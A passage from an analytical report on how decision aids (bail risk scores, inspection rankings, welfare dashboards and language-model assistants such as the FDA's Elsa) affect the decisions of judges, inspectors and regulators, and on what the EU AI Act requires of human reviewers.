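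Suppose the chance of misconduct is 20 percent and the judge would suffer 10 units of blame for it. Demanding money bail has a 50 percent chance of keeping the defendant in jail, which would be as bad for the judge as 3 units of blame. The judge demands bail because 0.2 × 10 = 2 is more than 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If the state then recommends release without money bail, the judge can share the blame with whoever wrote the recommendation. If the judge's share is 6 units, the expected blame drops to 0.2 × 6 = 1.2, and the judge releases the defendant without bail, even though they still think the risk of misconduct is 20 percent.

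Advice to be strict should make leniency riskier for the judge. Albright cites a Milwaukee prosecutor who faced calls for removal after a man released on low bail committed a deadly crime. Critics objected partly that the bail did not match the risk assessment.

### What Kentucky's judges did

Albright could test the idea in Kentucky because judges there had the predictions before they had the recommendations. Court staff calculated a risk score from 0 to 24 points, and could tell the judge by telephone whether the risk was low, moderate or high. In June 2011 a new law recommended release without money bail for all low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. It recommended nothing for high-risk defendants, and the scoring stayed the same. If judges used the tool only for its predictions, the law should not have changed their decisions.

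Albright analysed about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013. Before the law, judges released about 31 percent of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. After it, that share rose by 15 percentage points relative to the share for high-risk defendants. Among defendants near the cut-off between moderate and high risk, the recommendation raised the share released without money bail by about 6 points, from 16 percent.

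The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional, so some of the change may have come from new information. Albright estimates that judges had already used the risk level in about 80 percent of cases. After allowing for the cases where they had not, she finds that the recommendation alone raised lenient decisions near the cut-off by 30 to 40 percent. The 80 percent estimate is imprecise because it relies on less than three months of data from before the law. But the effect also appeared among people accused of misdemeanours who had no risk factors, and whom any judge would have recognised as low-risk without the risk level. Their rate of release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 percent.

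A judge could override the recommendation just by saying a few words, such as "flight risk". By these estimates, judges still demanded money from more than half of the defendants for whom the law recommended leniency.

The study provides strong evidence that recommendations influence decisions separately from predictions, but weaker evidence that blame is the reason. Albright did not measure how much blame judges expected. Judges may have followed the recommendation because they respected the legislature's authority, or because the recommendation changed their idea of a normal decision. The immigration records cannot show whether blame is the reason either, because, as Albright points out, ICE changed its predictions at the same time as its recommendations.

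If inspectors are reluctant to skip visits because they fear blame, an agency that shows them only risk scores leaves them to answer for every café they skip. If the agency recommended postponing visits to low-scoring cafés, it would take on some of that responsibility, and inspectors should find it easier to postpone them. However, the recommendation would also protect an inspector who postponed a visit despite a credible report of rats.

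The choice of cut-off matters too. About 90 percent of Kentucky's defendants scored below 14 points and so qualified for leniency. To match what judges were already doing, the state would have had to recommend leniency only for scores below 4. The choice of cut-off could also greatly change how many shipments import reviewers hold, but it would have less effect on the number of inspections, which depends mainly on how many inspectors an agency has.

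### Whether software makes inspectors feel less free

Staff may also follow software because they feel they have no choice. De Boer and Raaphorst (2021) tested this in *Automation and discretion*, a study of the Dutch food and consumer product safety authority as it was introducing a system called INSPECT. Inspectors entered what they had observed, and the system produced a verdict on whether the business complied, and sometimes a fine. Inspectors needed a supervisor's permission to depart from the verdict.

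The researchers surveyed the authority's inspectors in autumn 2018 and analysed 549 complete responses, only 82 of them from inspectors who used INSPECT. The survey measured three aspects of enforcement style on ten-point scales: how strictly inspectors applied the rules, how much they explained rules and considered circumstances, and how far they took the views of others, such as colleagues, into account. The researchers also measured perceived discretion, or how free inspectors feel to make their own decisions, by asking whether the authority's intervention policy felt like a harness.

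Inspectors who used INSPECT described themselves as stricter and felt they had less discretion. They also took others' views into account more, although the researchers had expected the opposite. They explained rules and considered circumstances about as much as their colleagues did. All the differences were small, roughly half a point or less, and only the difference in strictness was statistically significant at the 5 percent level (p = 0.044, compared with p = 0.069 for discretion).

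Feeling less free did not explain the extra strictness. After de Boer and Raaphorst adjusted for how strongly inspectors believed in obeying rules, those who felt less free were no stricter than the others, though they reported explaining less and considering circumstances less. The researchers suggest that entering observations into a system made of rules may draw inspectors' attention to the rules, whether or not they feel restricted.

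The survey cannot establish that INSPECT caused any of these differences, because the authority did not choose its users at random and may have started with teams that were already strict. The question about a harness also concerned the authority's policy, which applied to all inspectors, with or without INSPECT. INSPECT applied rules to an inspector's own observations, so the results may not hold for a tool that predicts which businesses are dangerous. Longer-term effects will remain unknown because the minister stopped the project in April 2019 over its cost and poor management.

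### What "risk" means in four countries

The same Dutch authority had also struggled with a scoring system for choosing which businesses to inspect. *Why regulators assess risk differently* (Borraz, Beaussier and colleagues, 2022) compared that system with those in England, Germany and France, using 50 interviews, a survey and official documents. EU law, which then applied in England, required all four countries to base food inspections on risk. Inspectorates had to consider the hazards of the food, the business's record, the reliability of its own checks and any other sign of trouble. But the law did not specify how to combine these factors, and each country did it differently.

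| Country | How the score works | Businesses it favours for inspection |
|---|---|---|
| England | Adds points for hazard, compliance and confidence in management | A wide range |
| Germany | Adds up to 120 points for hazard and 80 for likely non-compliance | A wide range |
| France | Multiplies hazard, production volume, customers' vulnerability and past record | Large producers |
| Netherlands (from 2007, since abandoned) | Uses only the past record | Businesses with violations |

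In France, a large producer of hazardous food for vulnerable customers scores 320 even with a perfect record:

40 × 4 × 2 × 1 = 320.

A small producer of equally hazardous food, with ordinary customers and the worst possible record, scores only half as much:

40 × 1 × 1 × 4 = 160.

England and Germany would put the second business first. French inspectors make the record matter even less in practice, because they seldom award the best or worst grade. One told the researchers that most businesses get a B, and if almost all businesses have the same grade, grades hardly affect their order.

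Dutch officials argued that a business that fully complied with the law should not endanger consumers, however hazardous its products. An official at England's Food Standards Agency similarly complained that English hospital kitchens stay in the highest category no matter how well they are run. French inspectors replied that one failure at a large producer can harm far more people than one at a restaurant.

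These disagreements affect how researchers should judge overrides. Suppose a French inspector skips the spotless baby-milk factory at the top of her list and visits a small dairy with a terrible record instead. Her hit rate will probably rise, but she has departed from her agency's definition of risk, which gives more weight to how many people a failure could hurt. In a study that counted only violations, her judgement would look better than the tool's.

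Borraz and colleagues trace the differences to national law and business organisation. French inspectors worried that judging a firm's willingness to comply would breach the constitutional principle of equality. German firms can challenge inspection decisions in court, which encouraged the authorities to write long lists of precise criteria. Dutch regulators trusted industry schemes to control hazards. This account fits all four countries, but four are too few to rule out other explanations.

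Inspectors in all four countries said the scores had mostly formalised how they already set priorities, so high agreement with a score is poor evidence that it changed anyone's mind. The scores did give inspectorates some protection. German businesses used to complain that an inspector "just does not like my face", and a written score made such complaints harder to sustain. A French union representative said the score gave local managers "some comfort, including judicially". These remarks fit Albright's account of blame, but they come from interviews and do not measure blame's effect.

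The Dutch system broke down partly because it needed recent inspections. A business not inspected for two years lost its rating, and inspections fell by about a quarter between 2010 and 2017. In 2020, senior inspectors said that more than half of businesses had no rating. By then the authority had turned to studying whole food chains for weak points. It left inspectors to decide which businesses to visit, and one said they used "gut feeling".

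### Targets and the cases staff choose

Supervisors check case files to stop labour inspectors from abusing their freedom, and inspectorates may also set targets that make inspectors compete with one another. If the target is a number of visits, inspectors have reason to avoid large sites like the chemical plant described earlier, even if the ranking is good.

Suppose an inspector has 20 working days. The tool recommends factories, which take two days each to inspect, and half of them have a serious hazard. She could instead visit small workshops, which take half a day each, and a tenth of them have a serious hazard. She would find 5 serious hazards in 10 factory visits, or 4 in 40 workshop visits. If her manager counts visits, ignoring the tool makes her look four times as productive.

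Reforms meant to make inspectors more selective can fail for related reasons. *Reform and the inspection encounter* (2022) is a case study of the Dutch health and safety inspectorate, which wanted its inspections to be more selective and more accountable. Whether inspectors adopted the reforms depended on their idea of a good inspection, their strategic behaviour and how managers oversaw their work. The ways inspectors coped with the reforms undermined both aims. The study concerns a wider reform, not a single tool or quota, so it supports the general argument more than it supports the arithmetic above.

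*The Digital Welfare State*, Kersing's 2026 doctoral thesis, examines what happens when software makes performance visible in welfare administration. It looks at a dashboard that Rotterdam introduced for work coaches, the officials who help unemployed people find jobs. The dashboard displays facts about each coach's clients and flags missing information, but makes no predictions. It is mainly meant to help coaches plan their work and match clients with vacancies. The study draws on 34 interviews with coaches, managers and other staff, and on observations of meetings, in September and October 2021.

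The dashboard let staff compare their results, and managers whose teams did well enjoyed the competition. Ordinary coaches were more likely to find it threatening, and one compared it to a battle. Kersing reports that some coaches began to concentrate on clients who were easy to help, but the evidence is thin, because the coach quoted also spoke of focusing on clients who needed the most attention. Another coach, who wanted clients never to have to come back, was unhappy that the dashboard counted people leaving benefits.

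Managers also received figures on missing data and ran eight-week campaigns to complete the records. One coach used the first meeting with each new client to fill in the required boxes, and got to know the person only at the second. Another admitted entering data just to avoid a manager's questions. A regulator that rewards complete records may also find that staff fill them in with little care.

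### Who does the data work

Before the dashboard, Rotterdam's team managers assigned coaches their files, for example ten a week. Afterwards, coaches had to plan their own caseloads, which averaged about 120 people, though they considered 80 manageable. They estimated that administration connected with the dashboard took up 70 to 80 percent of their time, leaving the rest for personal contact with clients. The pandemic had also added to their workload.

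Kersing found that coaches who liked planning and wanted to help as many people as possible used the dashboard willingly. Those who saw personal contact as the main part of the job tended to put off entering data, or entered as little as they could. Many of them simply wanted more time with clients.

The city also created quality officers, who analysed each team's data and checked for gaps, while managers were supposed to spend more time supporting coaches. But neither group wanted to do the monitoring. Some quality officers handed it back to the managers. Experienced coaches who had been asked only to train their colleagues began checking up on them. One of these coaches also checked the quality officer's lists, and acknowledged that this duplicated the work.

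Other experienced coaches collected requests for changes to the dashboard and took them to the data team, which gave these coaches influence over what everyone else had to record. But the city made only changes that suited all the teams, so the two specialised teams, whose clients included asylum seekers and former prisoners, could not get the dashboard adapted to their work. The official in charge eventually left these two teams out of the project.

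An inspectorate could have the same problem if most of its staff inspect restaurants and a few inspect slaughterhouses. The restaurant inspectors would probably decide which facts the software recorded, so the slaughterhouse inspectors would have good reason to ignore it.

### What managers can change

Turning a prediction into an explicit recommendation is the best-tested of these measures, because of the evidence from Kentucky. Milder suggestions may also work, as optional completion dates seem to have done in Peru. Neither result shows whether the advice was good, so an agency should check that before making the advice more persuasive.

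A manager can also change who may override the tool. The American inspection departments interviewed by Boston's researchers generally let inspectors decide, whereas Dutch inspectors using INSPECT needed permission. Each agency had one rule for everyone, so these cases cannot show what would happen if a manager changed it. Requiring permission will probably discourage good overrides as well as careless ones, especially when supervisors are busy or inspectors fear looking difficult.

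Managers can use recorded reasons for overrides to find faults in the tool, but others can use them against the person who disagreed with it. Kentucky began requiring a reason at the same time as it introduced the recommendation, so Albright's study does not separate their effects. An agency that wants honest reasons could promise not to punish a well-explained override that turns out badly, though this is only a suggestion.

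The evidence for feedback is stronger, though it does not concern prediction tools. In King County's randomised trial of paired visits and weekly meetings, feedback from colleagues changed how inspectors cited violations. None of the studies here tested what happens when staff regularly learn how their overrides turned out. Rotterdam's coaches received plenty of feedback, but much of it was about missing data rather than whether they had chosen well.

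There is also no direct test of changing what performance reviews count without changing the tool. A labour inspectorate could give credit for the difficulty of a visit, so that a two-day factory inspection counted as much as four half-day workshop visits. This would remove the penalty for following the ranking in the earlier example. But inspectors might then stretch a one-day visit to two, so the inspectorate would have to set the credit in advance, based on the size and type of site.

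Involving staff in design is often recommended, but the evidence for it is mixed. English food officers broadly supported their scoring system, and Borraz and colleagues attribute this partly to local officers having developed it in the 1990s. But German inspectors also broadly supported theirs, which federal and state officials had negotiated with industry. In Rotterdam, a former work coach led the project and recruited other coaches to improve the dashboard, yet many of their colleagues still resisted it. Most of the recruits had volunteered because they already liked working with data. A manager who wants to know why some staff avoid a tool should therefore recruit some of them too.

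## Language-model assistants in regulatory agencies

Rotterdam's work coaches spent most of their working time on records and planning. Agencies hope that language-model assistants will take over some of this kind of work. Staff have adopted the assistants quickly, but there is little evidence on whether they help staff make better decisions. In one randomised trial, staff at a financial regulator answered questions about a long document faster and somewhat better with an assistant. No trial from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured the quality of a regulator's decisions.

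### Why a summary is harder to check than a score

A reviewer who doubts a risk score has one number to compare with the facts of the case. A summary contains dozens of statements, and any of them could be wrong. Suppose a summary of a drug trial makes 40 statements, each with a 99 percent chance of being right, and the errors are unrelated. The chance that the whole summary is right is

0.99^40 ≈ 0.67.

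One summary in three would then contain an error, and the reviewer would have to check all 40 statements to be sure of finding it.

Some errors are also hard to catch with a quick check. ANS's *The DOE’s plan for AI in NRC licensing* reports that Gordian, a tool for preparing nuclear licensing documents, did not always distinguish a parameter's safety limits from its operating range. Both sets of numbers may appear in the source, so a reviewer who only confirms that a number is there will miss the mistake.

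The only sure way to find an omission from a summary is to read the original, which is the work the summary was supposed to save. Britain's Home Office tested an assistant that summarises asylum interviews, whose transcripts can exceed 50 pages. According to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), staff with summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster, a saving of 32 percent. That implies about 72 minutes without a summary and 49 with one. Some of the saving may come from finding the important passages sooner, but a caseworker who still read every page as carefully as before would save no time.

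Links to the original passages make it easier to check what a summary includes, but not what it leaves out. The Home Office's summaries had no references to the original passages, and some users said the summaries saved little time for that reason. In an opinion reported by EIN, an immigration-law information service, lawyers object that the tool creates new text for the decision-maker instead of organising the original.

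Giving a model documents to consult usually reduces its errors, but Adam Rodman of Harvard Medical School warns in BioSpace's *FDA’s AI Rollout Raises Questions Around Readiness, Legality* that it may make the remaining errors harder to spot.

### Elsa at the FDA

The FDA launched an assistant called Elsa for its whole staff on 2 June 2025. In its announcement, the FDA said Elsa could summarise reports of side effects, compare drug labels and write computer code. The agency was already using it to speed up reviews of clinical trial plans and to identify inspection targets. Marty Makary, then the commissioner, said a reviewer had told him that a task that used to take two to three days now took six minutes, but he did not say how long the reviewer spent checking the result.

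FDA staff gave mixed accounts of Elsa, the agency's AI tool, in *FDA's Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff* (Al-Faruque, 2025). One reviewer uploaded test reports, asked Elsa about them and compared them with international standards. The reviewer then checked the answers and found only two minor mistakes. Two senior officials asked general questions and got outdated answers, including the name of the previous commissioner, because the model had no information from after April 2024.

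In July, six current and former officials described worse problems to CNN. They said Elsa could summarise meetings but had cited studies that do not exist, according to PharmExec's *Can AI Accelerate Clinical Review at FDA?* (2025). One said that anything they didn't have time to double-check was "unreliable". Another, quoted in *FDA's Elsa tool faces criticism for hallucinating scientific data*, said they wasted a lot of extra time because of the "heightened vigilance" it required. The Decoder's *FDA is using an AI system* reports that Jeremy Walsh, the agency's head of AI, acknowledged the problem. Makary pointed out that staff could choose whether to use Elsa.

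The good and bad accounts of Elsa can both be true, because some of its answers are easier to check than others. A reviewer who asks about a report she has just uploaded can check the answer against it, but one who asks for relevant research has to search for every study Elsa cites. The complaints come from a handful of anonymous staff, so they cannot establish how often Elsa was wrong, and they concern software that the agency has since replaced.

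Athni (2026) reports in *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review* that the agency released Elsa 2.0 and 3.0 within months and switched the underlying model from Anthropic's Claude to Google's Gemini. On 6 May 2026 it released Elsa 4.0 along with HALO, a platform that combines more than 40 separate data systems. Staff can now ask Elsa to search the agency's data directly instead of finding and uploading documents themselves.

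Elsa's access to 40 systems should save reviewers a good deal of searching, but it also changes what they have to check. A reviewer who uploaded three reports herself knew what Elsa had to work with, but she may not know which relevant report Elsa failed to find in its own search. Athni warns that such errors could spread through a review, and that correcting them could make reviews longer.

The FDA says its experts verify all inputs, analytic processes and uses of the output, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA AI tool Elsa 4.0 and HALO unveiled*. This verification requires staff, and the health department dismissed about 3,500 FDA employees in April 2025 before rehiring some of them. That June the agency missed a deadline for a drug decision, and the manufacturer said the FDA had blamed its heavy workload and limited resources. Reviewers under this kind of pressure have more reason to use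 an assistant and less time to check its output. Athni adds that reviewers who seldom read the original evidence may lose the skill to judge it over time.

The people who introduced Elsa have also left. In *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, Bilodeau (2026) reports the departures of Makary, Walsh and the acting chief information officer, Sridhar Mantha. The acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, says AI remains a top priority, but Tala Fakhouri, a specialist in AI and regulatory strategy, told Bilodeau it was unclear who was now leading the agency-wide work.

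Under an executive order of September 2026, US agencies now write "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI", according to the FDA's website (FDA, 2026). The new term covers the same tools.

### What the 90 percent figure measures

In April 2026 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., told a House committee that more than 90 percent of FDA reviewers were using AI tools to speed up drug approvals. This is a loose measure of use, because a reviewer who uses AI to edit an email once a month might count the same as one who has Elsa summarise every clinical trial.

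Heavy use of a tool does not show that staff trust it. The reviewer who found two minor mistakes used Elsa and checked its output. To measure trust, the agency could record how often reviewers open the source before they copy a statement into a report, and whether they do so less over time.

Neither measure shows whether reviews have improved. To find out, the FDA would have to compare how many serious safety problems reviewers find with and without Elsa, and it does not appear to have published such a comparison. FDA officials told a conference in 2026 that AI was not making regulatory decisions and that inspectors could not yet rely on it in real time during visits. But Makary said it was helping to identify low-risk facilities for a pilot of one-day inspections, so it may already affect how closely inspectors look at a factory.

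### Faster nuclear licensing

Basia Sall, chief data officer of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, said in June 2026 that AI was shortening licensing reviews. *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says* (Graham, 2026) reports that it was shortening them by months.

Reviews have certainly become faster than planned. The table uses figures from the NRC's *Licensing Efficiencies*.

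| Review | Planned months | Actual months | Resources saved against estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kairos Hermes 1 | 21 | 18 | 6% |
| Kairos Hermes 2 | 14 | 10 | 43% |
| NuScale US460 | 24 | 22 | 8% |
| TerraPower Kemmerer 1 | 27 | 18 | 11% |

These figures do not isolate the effect of AI, and some of them cannot be due to it. The commission issued the two Hermes permits in 2023 and 2024, but it delivered its first internal AI tool, SimplifAI, only in 2025, according to an NRC timeline. The Kemmerer review took a third less time than planned but used only 11 percent fewer resources. If software had done much of the reviewers' work, resource use should have fallen more. The commission probably saved most of the time by doing the same work sooner.

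The NRC had strong reasons to hurry. A presidential order set deadlines of 12 and 18 months, and the commission brought the Kemmerer schedule forward by six months. According to Murphy (2026), in *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*, the commission is also rewriting its rules and has proposed narrower environmental reviews. Those reviews would take less time with or without AI.

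Larger published figures are forecasts. *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews* (Dave, 2026) projects that a redesigned process at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could cut review time by 65 percent and labour by up to 77 percent. The commission's own plans are more modest. *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports only four uses of AI in the commission's inventory. Its chief AI officer, Caroline Carusone, said in September that it was still "exploring" efficiencies in licensing. She wants inspectors to spend less time on administration and reviewers to find information faster, without any loss of quality or independence. Time savings are much easier to measure than quality or independence, so a manager could report success without knowing whether either had suffered.

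### Inspection notes and public tips

Some inspectors already use assistants to review evidence they gathered themselves. The US Department of Veterans Affairs Office of Inspector General (VA OIG), which inspects the department's hospitals, uses Microsoft's Copilot Chat to review interview transcripts, documents, questionnaire answers and physical observations, according to Graham's *VA watchdog uses AI to help compile healthcare facility audits* (2026). The office also has tools that transcribe and summarise recorded interviews, according to its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategies* (2025).

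An inspector who conducted an interview has a good chance of noticing that the summary leaves out a nurse's remark about a broken alarm, but a colleague who writes the final report from thirty summaries has almost no chance. VA OIG could therefore ask inspectors to approve the summaries of their own interviews. It asked for similar care in a separate review, when it told the department's health service to define which clinical uses of AI chat tools are permitted.

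Assistants can also affect which information reaches staff. Researchers working with the EPA built a system to sort pollution tips from the public. According to *Not Your Typical Government Tipline* (2026), it raised the share of tips sent to the right place from 31.8 to 82.4 percent and filtered out three-quarters of the irrelevant ones. This is a large gain for an overloaded office, but the figures measure the software's performance, not what staff did with the tips. Staff would also never see a good tip that the system wrongly discarded, unless the agency had someone read a random sample of the discards.

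### Writing rules with AI

US agencies have begun to use language-model assistants in rulemaking. Lee (2026) reports in *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses one to judge whether each public comment supports a proposed rule, opposes it or is neutral, and that the Department of Transportation uses another to sort comments.

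Senior Transportation Department officials want Google's Gemini to draft proposed rules "in a matter of minutes or even seconds", according to the law blog Notice & Comment. Staff feared that their job would be reduced to having "to proofread this machine product", a phrase quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*. Mike Horton, the department's former AI chief, compared the plan to letting a high school intern write regulations. The department has 4,000 fewer employees than before, according to AutoConnectedCar's *USDOT Plans on Using Artificial Intelligence (AI) to Write Regulations* (2026). More than 100 of those who left were attorneys, who would be well placed to catch legal errors in a draft.

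*Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) describes the same tension across the government, which is cutting its workforce while trying to rescind many regulations and is turning to AI to make up for the lost staff.

The housing department and the consumer finance bureau used software called SweetREX to recommend changes to rules. The Center for Progressive Reform reports that the agencies presumed its recommendations were correct and made staff justify any disagreement in writing. ICE officers faced a similar requirement when they disagreed with their detention tool.

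Former federal officials told Lee that courts might overturn rules made with AI. Agencies must by law reason their way to a rule, and people generally can't reconstruct how a language model reached its conclusion. The risk probably depends on the task. An agency that has software sort 50,000 comments can still read the important ones and give its own reasons, but an agency that adopts a justification drafted by a model may have no other reasoning to show. Jason Conaty, a lawyer at Hogan Lovells, described a related problem with drug decisions, telling BioSpace that the record an agency gives a court may not show what the AI contributed. These are predictions about how judges will rule. An agency could reduce the risk by keeping the instructions given to the model, its drafts and the changes staff made.

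### What trials with civil servants have measured

The best trial in a regulator took place at the Central Bank of Ireland, which supervises banks and insurers. Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context*, gave 143 staff one of two tasks and randomly chose who could use an AI assistant.

In the first task, staff answered questions about an insurer's annual solvency report. Graders who did not know who had used the assistant marked the answers from 0 to 4. The average was 2.21 with the assistant and 1.89 without it, an improvement of 17 percent, and the average time fell from 50 to 33 minutes. After adjusting for people's backgrounds and their marks on an earlier test, the gain in quality was smaller:

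0.227 ÷ 1.89 ≈ 12 percent.

Even this may overstate the assistant's benefit. Two questions were phrased so that a plain yes or no seemed enough, but such answers earned low marks. Many unassisted staff answered that way, but hardly anyone with the assistant did, because it tended to produce longer answers. Participants also timed themselves, and about a quarter dropped out.

The assistant helped when the answer was in one part of the report, but its users did worse on questions that required facts from throughout the report. This matters for regulators because a reviewer often has to notice that a claim in one chapter conflicts with a table in another.

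In the second task, staff analysed insurance data. They scored 32.3 out of 40 with the assistant and 36.5 without it, and the assistant saved them no time. Participants had mostly chosen their own task, so this one attracted skilled analysts who had less to gain. Both assistants also ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and I expect a current model to do much better with data.

Many participants said they cross-checked the assistant's answers. In a survey after the trial, half of the respondents who had used the assistant said they had combined its answers with their own knowledge, and a third said they had submitted its answers unchanged. The trial did not test whether participants who cross-checked caught more errors.

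In the Home Office pilots, staff used the tools on live asylum claims. Besides the tool that summarised interviews, the department tested a search assistant for its policy notes on other countries, and the assistant saved 37 minutes per case. Quality assessors examined a sample of decisions and upheld a similar share of those made with and without each tool. However, the department did not assign staff at random, and its report does not give the number of decisions sampled.

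The pilot could not test whether caseworkers catch errors in the summaries, because specialists had already read every summary and removed the 9 percent that were inaccurate or incomplete. Even so, 23 percent of surveyed users were not fully confident in the summaries they received. The 23-minute saving does not include the specialists' time. If they spent more than 23 minutes checking each summary, the department lost time overall.

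Larger trials have taken place outside regulatory agencies. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* describes a chatbot for benefits caseworkers in Los Angeles that raised their accuracy by an average of 40 percent, with the largest gains on the hardest cases. But caseworkers tended to use it less over the course of a 14-week pilot in their normal work. The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs* reports that an AI assistant sped up judges' work in a randomised trial with 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan. Judges who decide more cases may decide some of them less well, so the number of cases cleared is not enough to evaluate such a tool.

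Trials of Microsoft's Copilot in general office work provide even less evidence about decisions. The UK Government's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* describes a trial with 20,000 officials, in which Britain's tax authority and company registry took part. Participants estimated that they saved 26 minutes a day, according to Computing's *Civil servants save two weeks a year with AI, report*. A separate evaluation at the Department for Business and Trade found small time savings but no evidence of higher productivity, according to Civil Service World's *Copilot* (2025). About 70 percent of the users there had volunteered. Leigh and Wong's *Investigating the productivity impact of Generative AI in the public sector* (2024) describes plans for an Australian trial in which senior officials would grade the work, but with only 10 to 20 participants. The trial registry lists no results.

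### Which findings about scores carry over

The evidence on defaults is probably the most applicable to language-model assistants. Kentucky's judges became more lenient when the law turned a risk level into a recommendation, and a finished draft from an assistant is also a recommendation. Staff who must justify every change to the draft, as with SweetREX, have an extra reason to leave it as it is.

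The reassuring results from Allegheny County carry over less well to language-model assistants. Screeners there made up for scores that were too low largely because they had heard the caller and could read the family's records. A reviewer who relies on a summary instead of reading the records loses the independent knowledge she would need to notice that something was missing. Her position is closer to that of the flight simulator volunteers who overlooked problems their aid had not flagged.

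Override rates are nearly useless for AI-drafted text. An import reviewer either holds a shipment or releases it, but someone editing a draft may change forty words and leave the one false sentence in place. Counting edits would reward people who make many stylistic changes. Counting the errors reviewers report has a problem much like selective labels, because the agency learns only about errors in passages someone chose to check.

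### A trial with known omissions

A medicines regulator could test its reviewers on closed applications. Suppose a panel of experts studies 200 files and agrees on five serious problems in each, or 1,000 in total. Two reviewers then assess each file separately, one with an assistant and one without, assigned at random. The assistant's summaries omit 100 of the problems.

| | Found without assistant | Found with assistant |
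|---|---|---|
| 900 problems in the summaries | 720 | 780 |
| 100 problems left out | 80 | 50 |
| Total | 800 | 830 |

In this invented result, reviewers using the assistant find more problems overall but miss half of the ones it leaves out, compared with a fifth when they work alone. The regulator would need to check what those 100 problems have in common. If they are scattered and fairly minor, the assistant is worth having. If most of them concern rare side effects in children, the regulator could repeatedly approve dangerous drugs without noticing a pattern.

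In a trial, some reviewers should get summaries with links to the source, and others should write down their main concerns before they see any summary. If the second group finds more of the problems that the summaries omit, the regulator should let reviewers read the key evidence first and then use the assistant as a check. This would save less time than starting with the summary, so the trial should count every hour, including any that specialists spend correcting summaries. Staffing and deadlines should stay the same throughout.

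The test files should also be recent applications whose reviews are still confidential. Regulators publish many of their decisions, and a model that has learned from a published review may seem to find problems that it is only repeating from that review. Elsa reached its fourth version within a year of its launch, so the regulator should set aside some of the files to repeat the test whenever the software changes.

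## What the law asks of human reviewers

Agencies often answer worries about faulty scores and summaries by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. EU law and US federal rules now require a human reviewer for some tools and describe what the reviewer must be able to do. Both provide for training, and EU law also provides for the power to override the tool. Neither guarantees reviewers enough time or protects them if they disagree with the tool and turn out to be wrong. Many of the inspection rankings described earlier also seem to fall outside the EU's new rules on AI.

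### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch childcare benefit case probably did most to shape the European debate, and it involved human reviewers from the start. From 2013, the Dutch tax administration, which also pays childcare benefit, used a model trained on past applications to give new ones a risk score. Staff checked the highest-scoring applications by hand. For some years, one of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen.

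Staff could read the application and ask parents for documents. But Amnesty International reported in 2021 that nobody told them why the model had given a family a high score, so they could not tell whether nationality had raised it.

The reviewers' checks were also a poor test of the model. The administration treated the benefit as all or nothing, so a parent who had missed part of a payment to the childminder might have to repay a whole year's benefit, sometimes tens of thousands of euros. Under such strict rules, a reviewer looking for mistakes in a file will often find one, whether or not the family is cheating.

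The model was only part of the scandal. Fraud teams also stopped payments to hundreds of parents at once, without needing an algorithm, because they suspected a childminding agency.

The Dutch data-protection authority concluded in 2020 that the tax administration's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined the administration €2.75 million. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee found violations of basic principles of the rule of law, and blamed ministers, parliament and the administrative courts as well as tax officials. The courts had upheld the all-or-nothing rule for years, so appeals often did not help.

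During these years, Dutch public bodies offered human review as a reassurance. *Netherlands* (Verboeket and van den Brink, 2026) describes a 2018 survey in which 48 percent of the responding authorities used algorithms, mainly to flag increased risks. Many stressed that a civil servant always reviewed or investigated the result before anyone made a decision. The tax administration could have given the same assurance, because civil servants also reviewed the applications its model flagged.

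### What the EU AI Act will require

The oversight duties in the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, apply to systems the Act classes as high-risk. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers, who develop these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, override or ignore that output in any particular case, and stop the system. The overseer must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the only cognitive bias the Act mentions.

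An agency that uses such a system has its own duties under *Article 26* of the EU AI Act. It must assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority", and give them the "necessary support". It must also monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and tell people when the system helps to make decisions about them. The logs could be useful after a fault like Allegheny County's if they record which score staff saw.

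Agencies do not have to comply with the high-risk duties yet. The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on 24 July, postponed them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new date for stand-alone systems, in fields such as migration and public benefits, is 2 December 2027.

Even then, the duty concerning automation bias may achieve little. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the duty will be hard to enforce, and that the Act's focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of the bias. An inspector can check whether staff attended a course, but not whether they remember it when they are busy. Awareness may not be enough either, since this kind of training only partly helped in the flight simulator experiments.

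### Which enforcement tools the Act leaves out

The Act's closed list of stand-alone high-risk uses, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*, includes entries for public benefits, law enforcement and migration. It has no entries for food hygiene, workplace safety, pollution, tax audits or the review of medicines.

In May 2026 the Commission published draft guidance on how to read the list. The guidance is not binding, but Jones Day, in *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026), expects the authorities that enforce the Act to use it as a benchmark. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the law-enforcement entry does not cover administrative work by tax and customs officials, such as non-punitive compliance checks. A customs tool that flags goods likely to break food-safety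 or environmental rules is therefore not high-risk, unless officials also use it to detect crimes. Entries that refer to assessing "natural persons" do not cover tools meant only for assessing companies.

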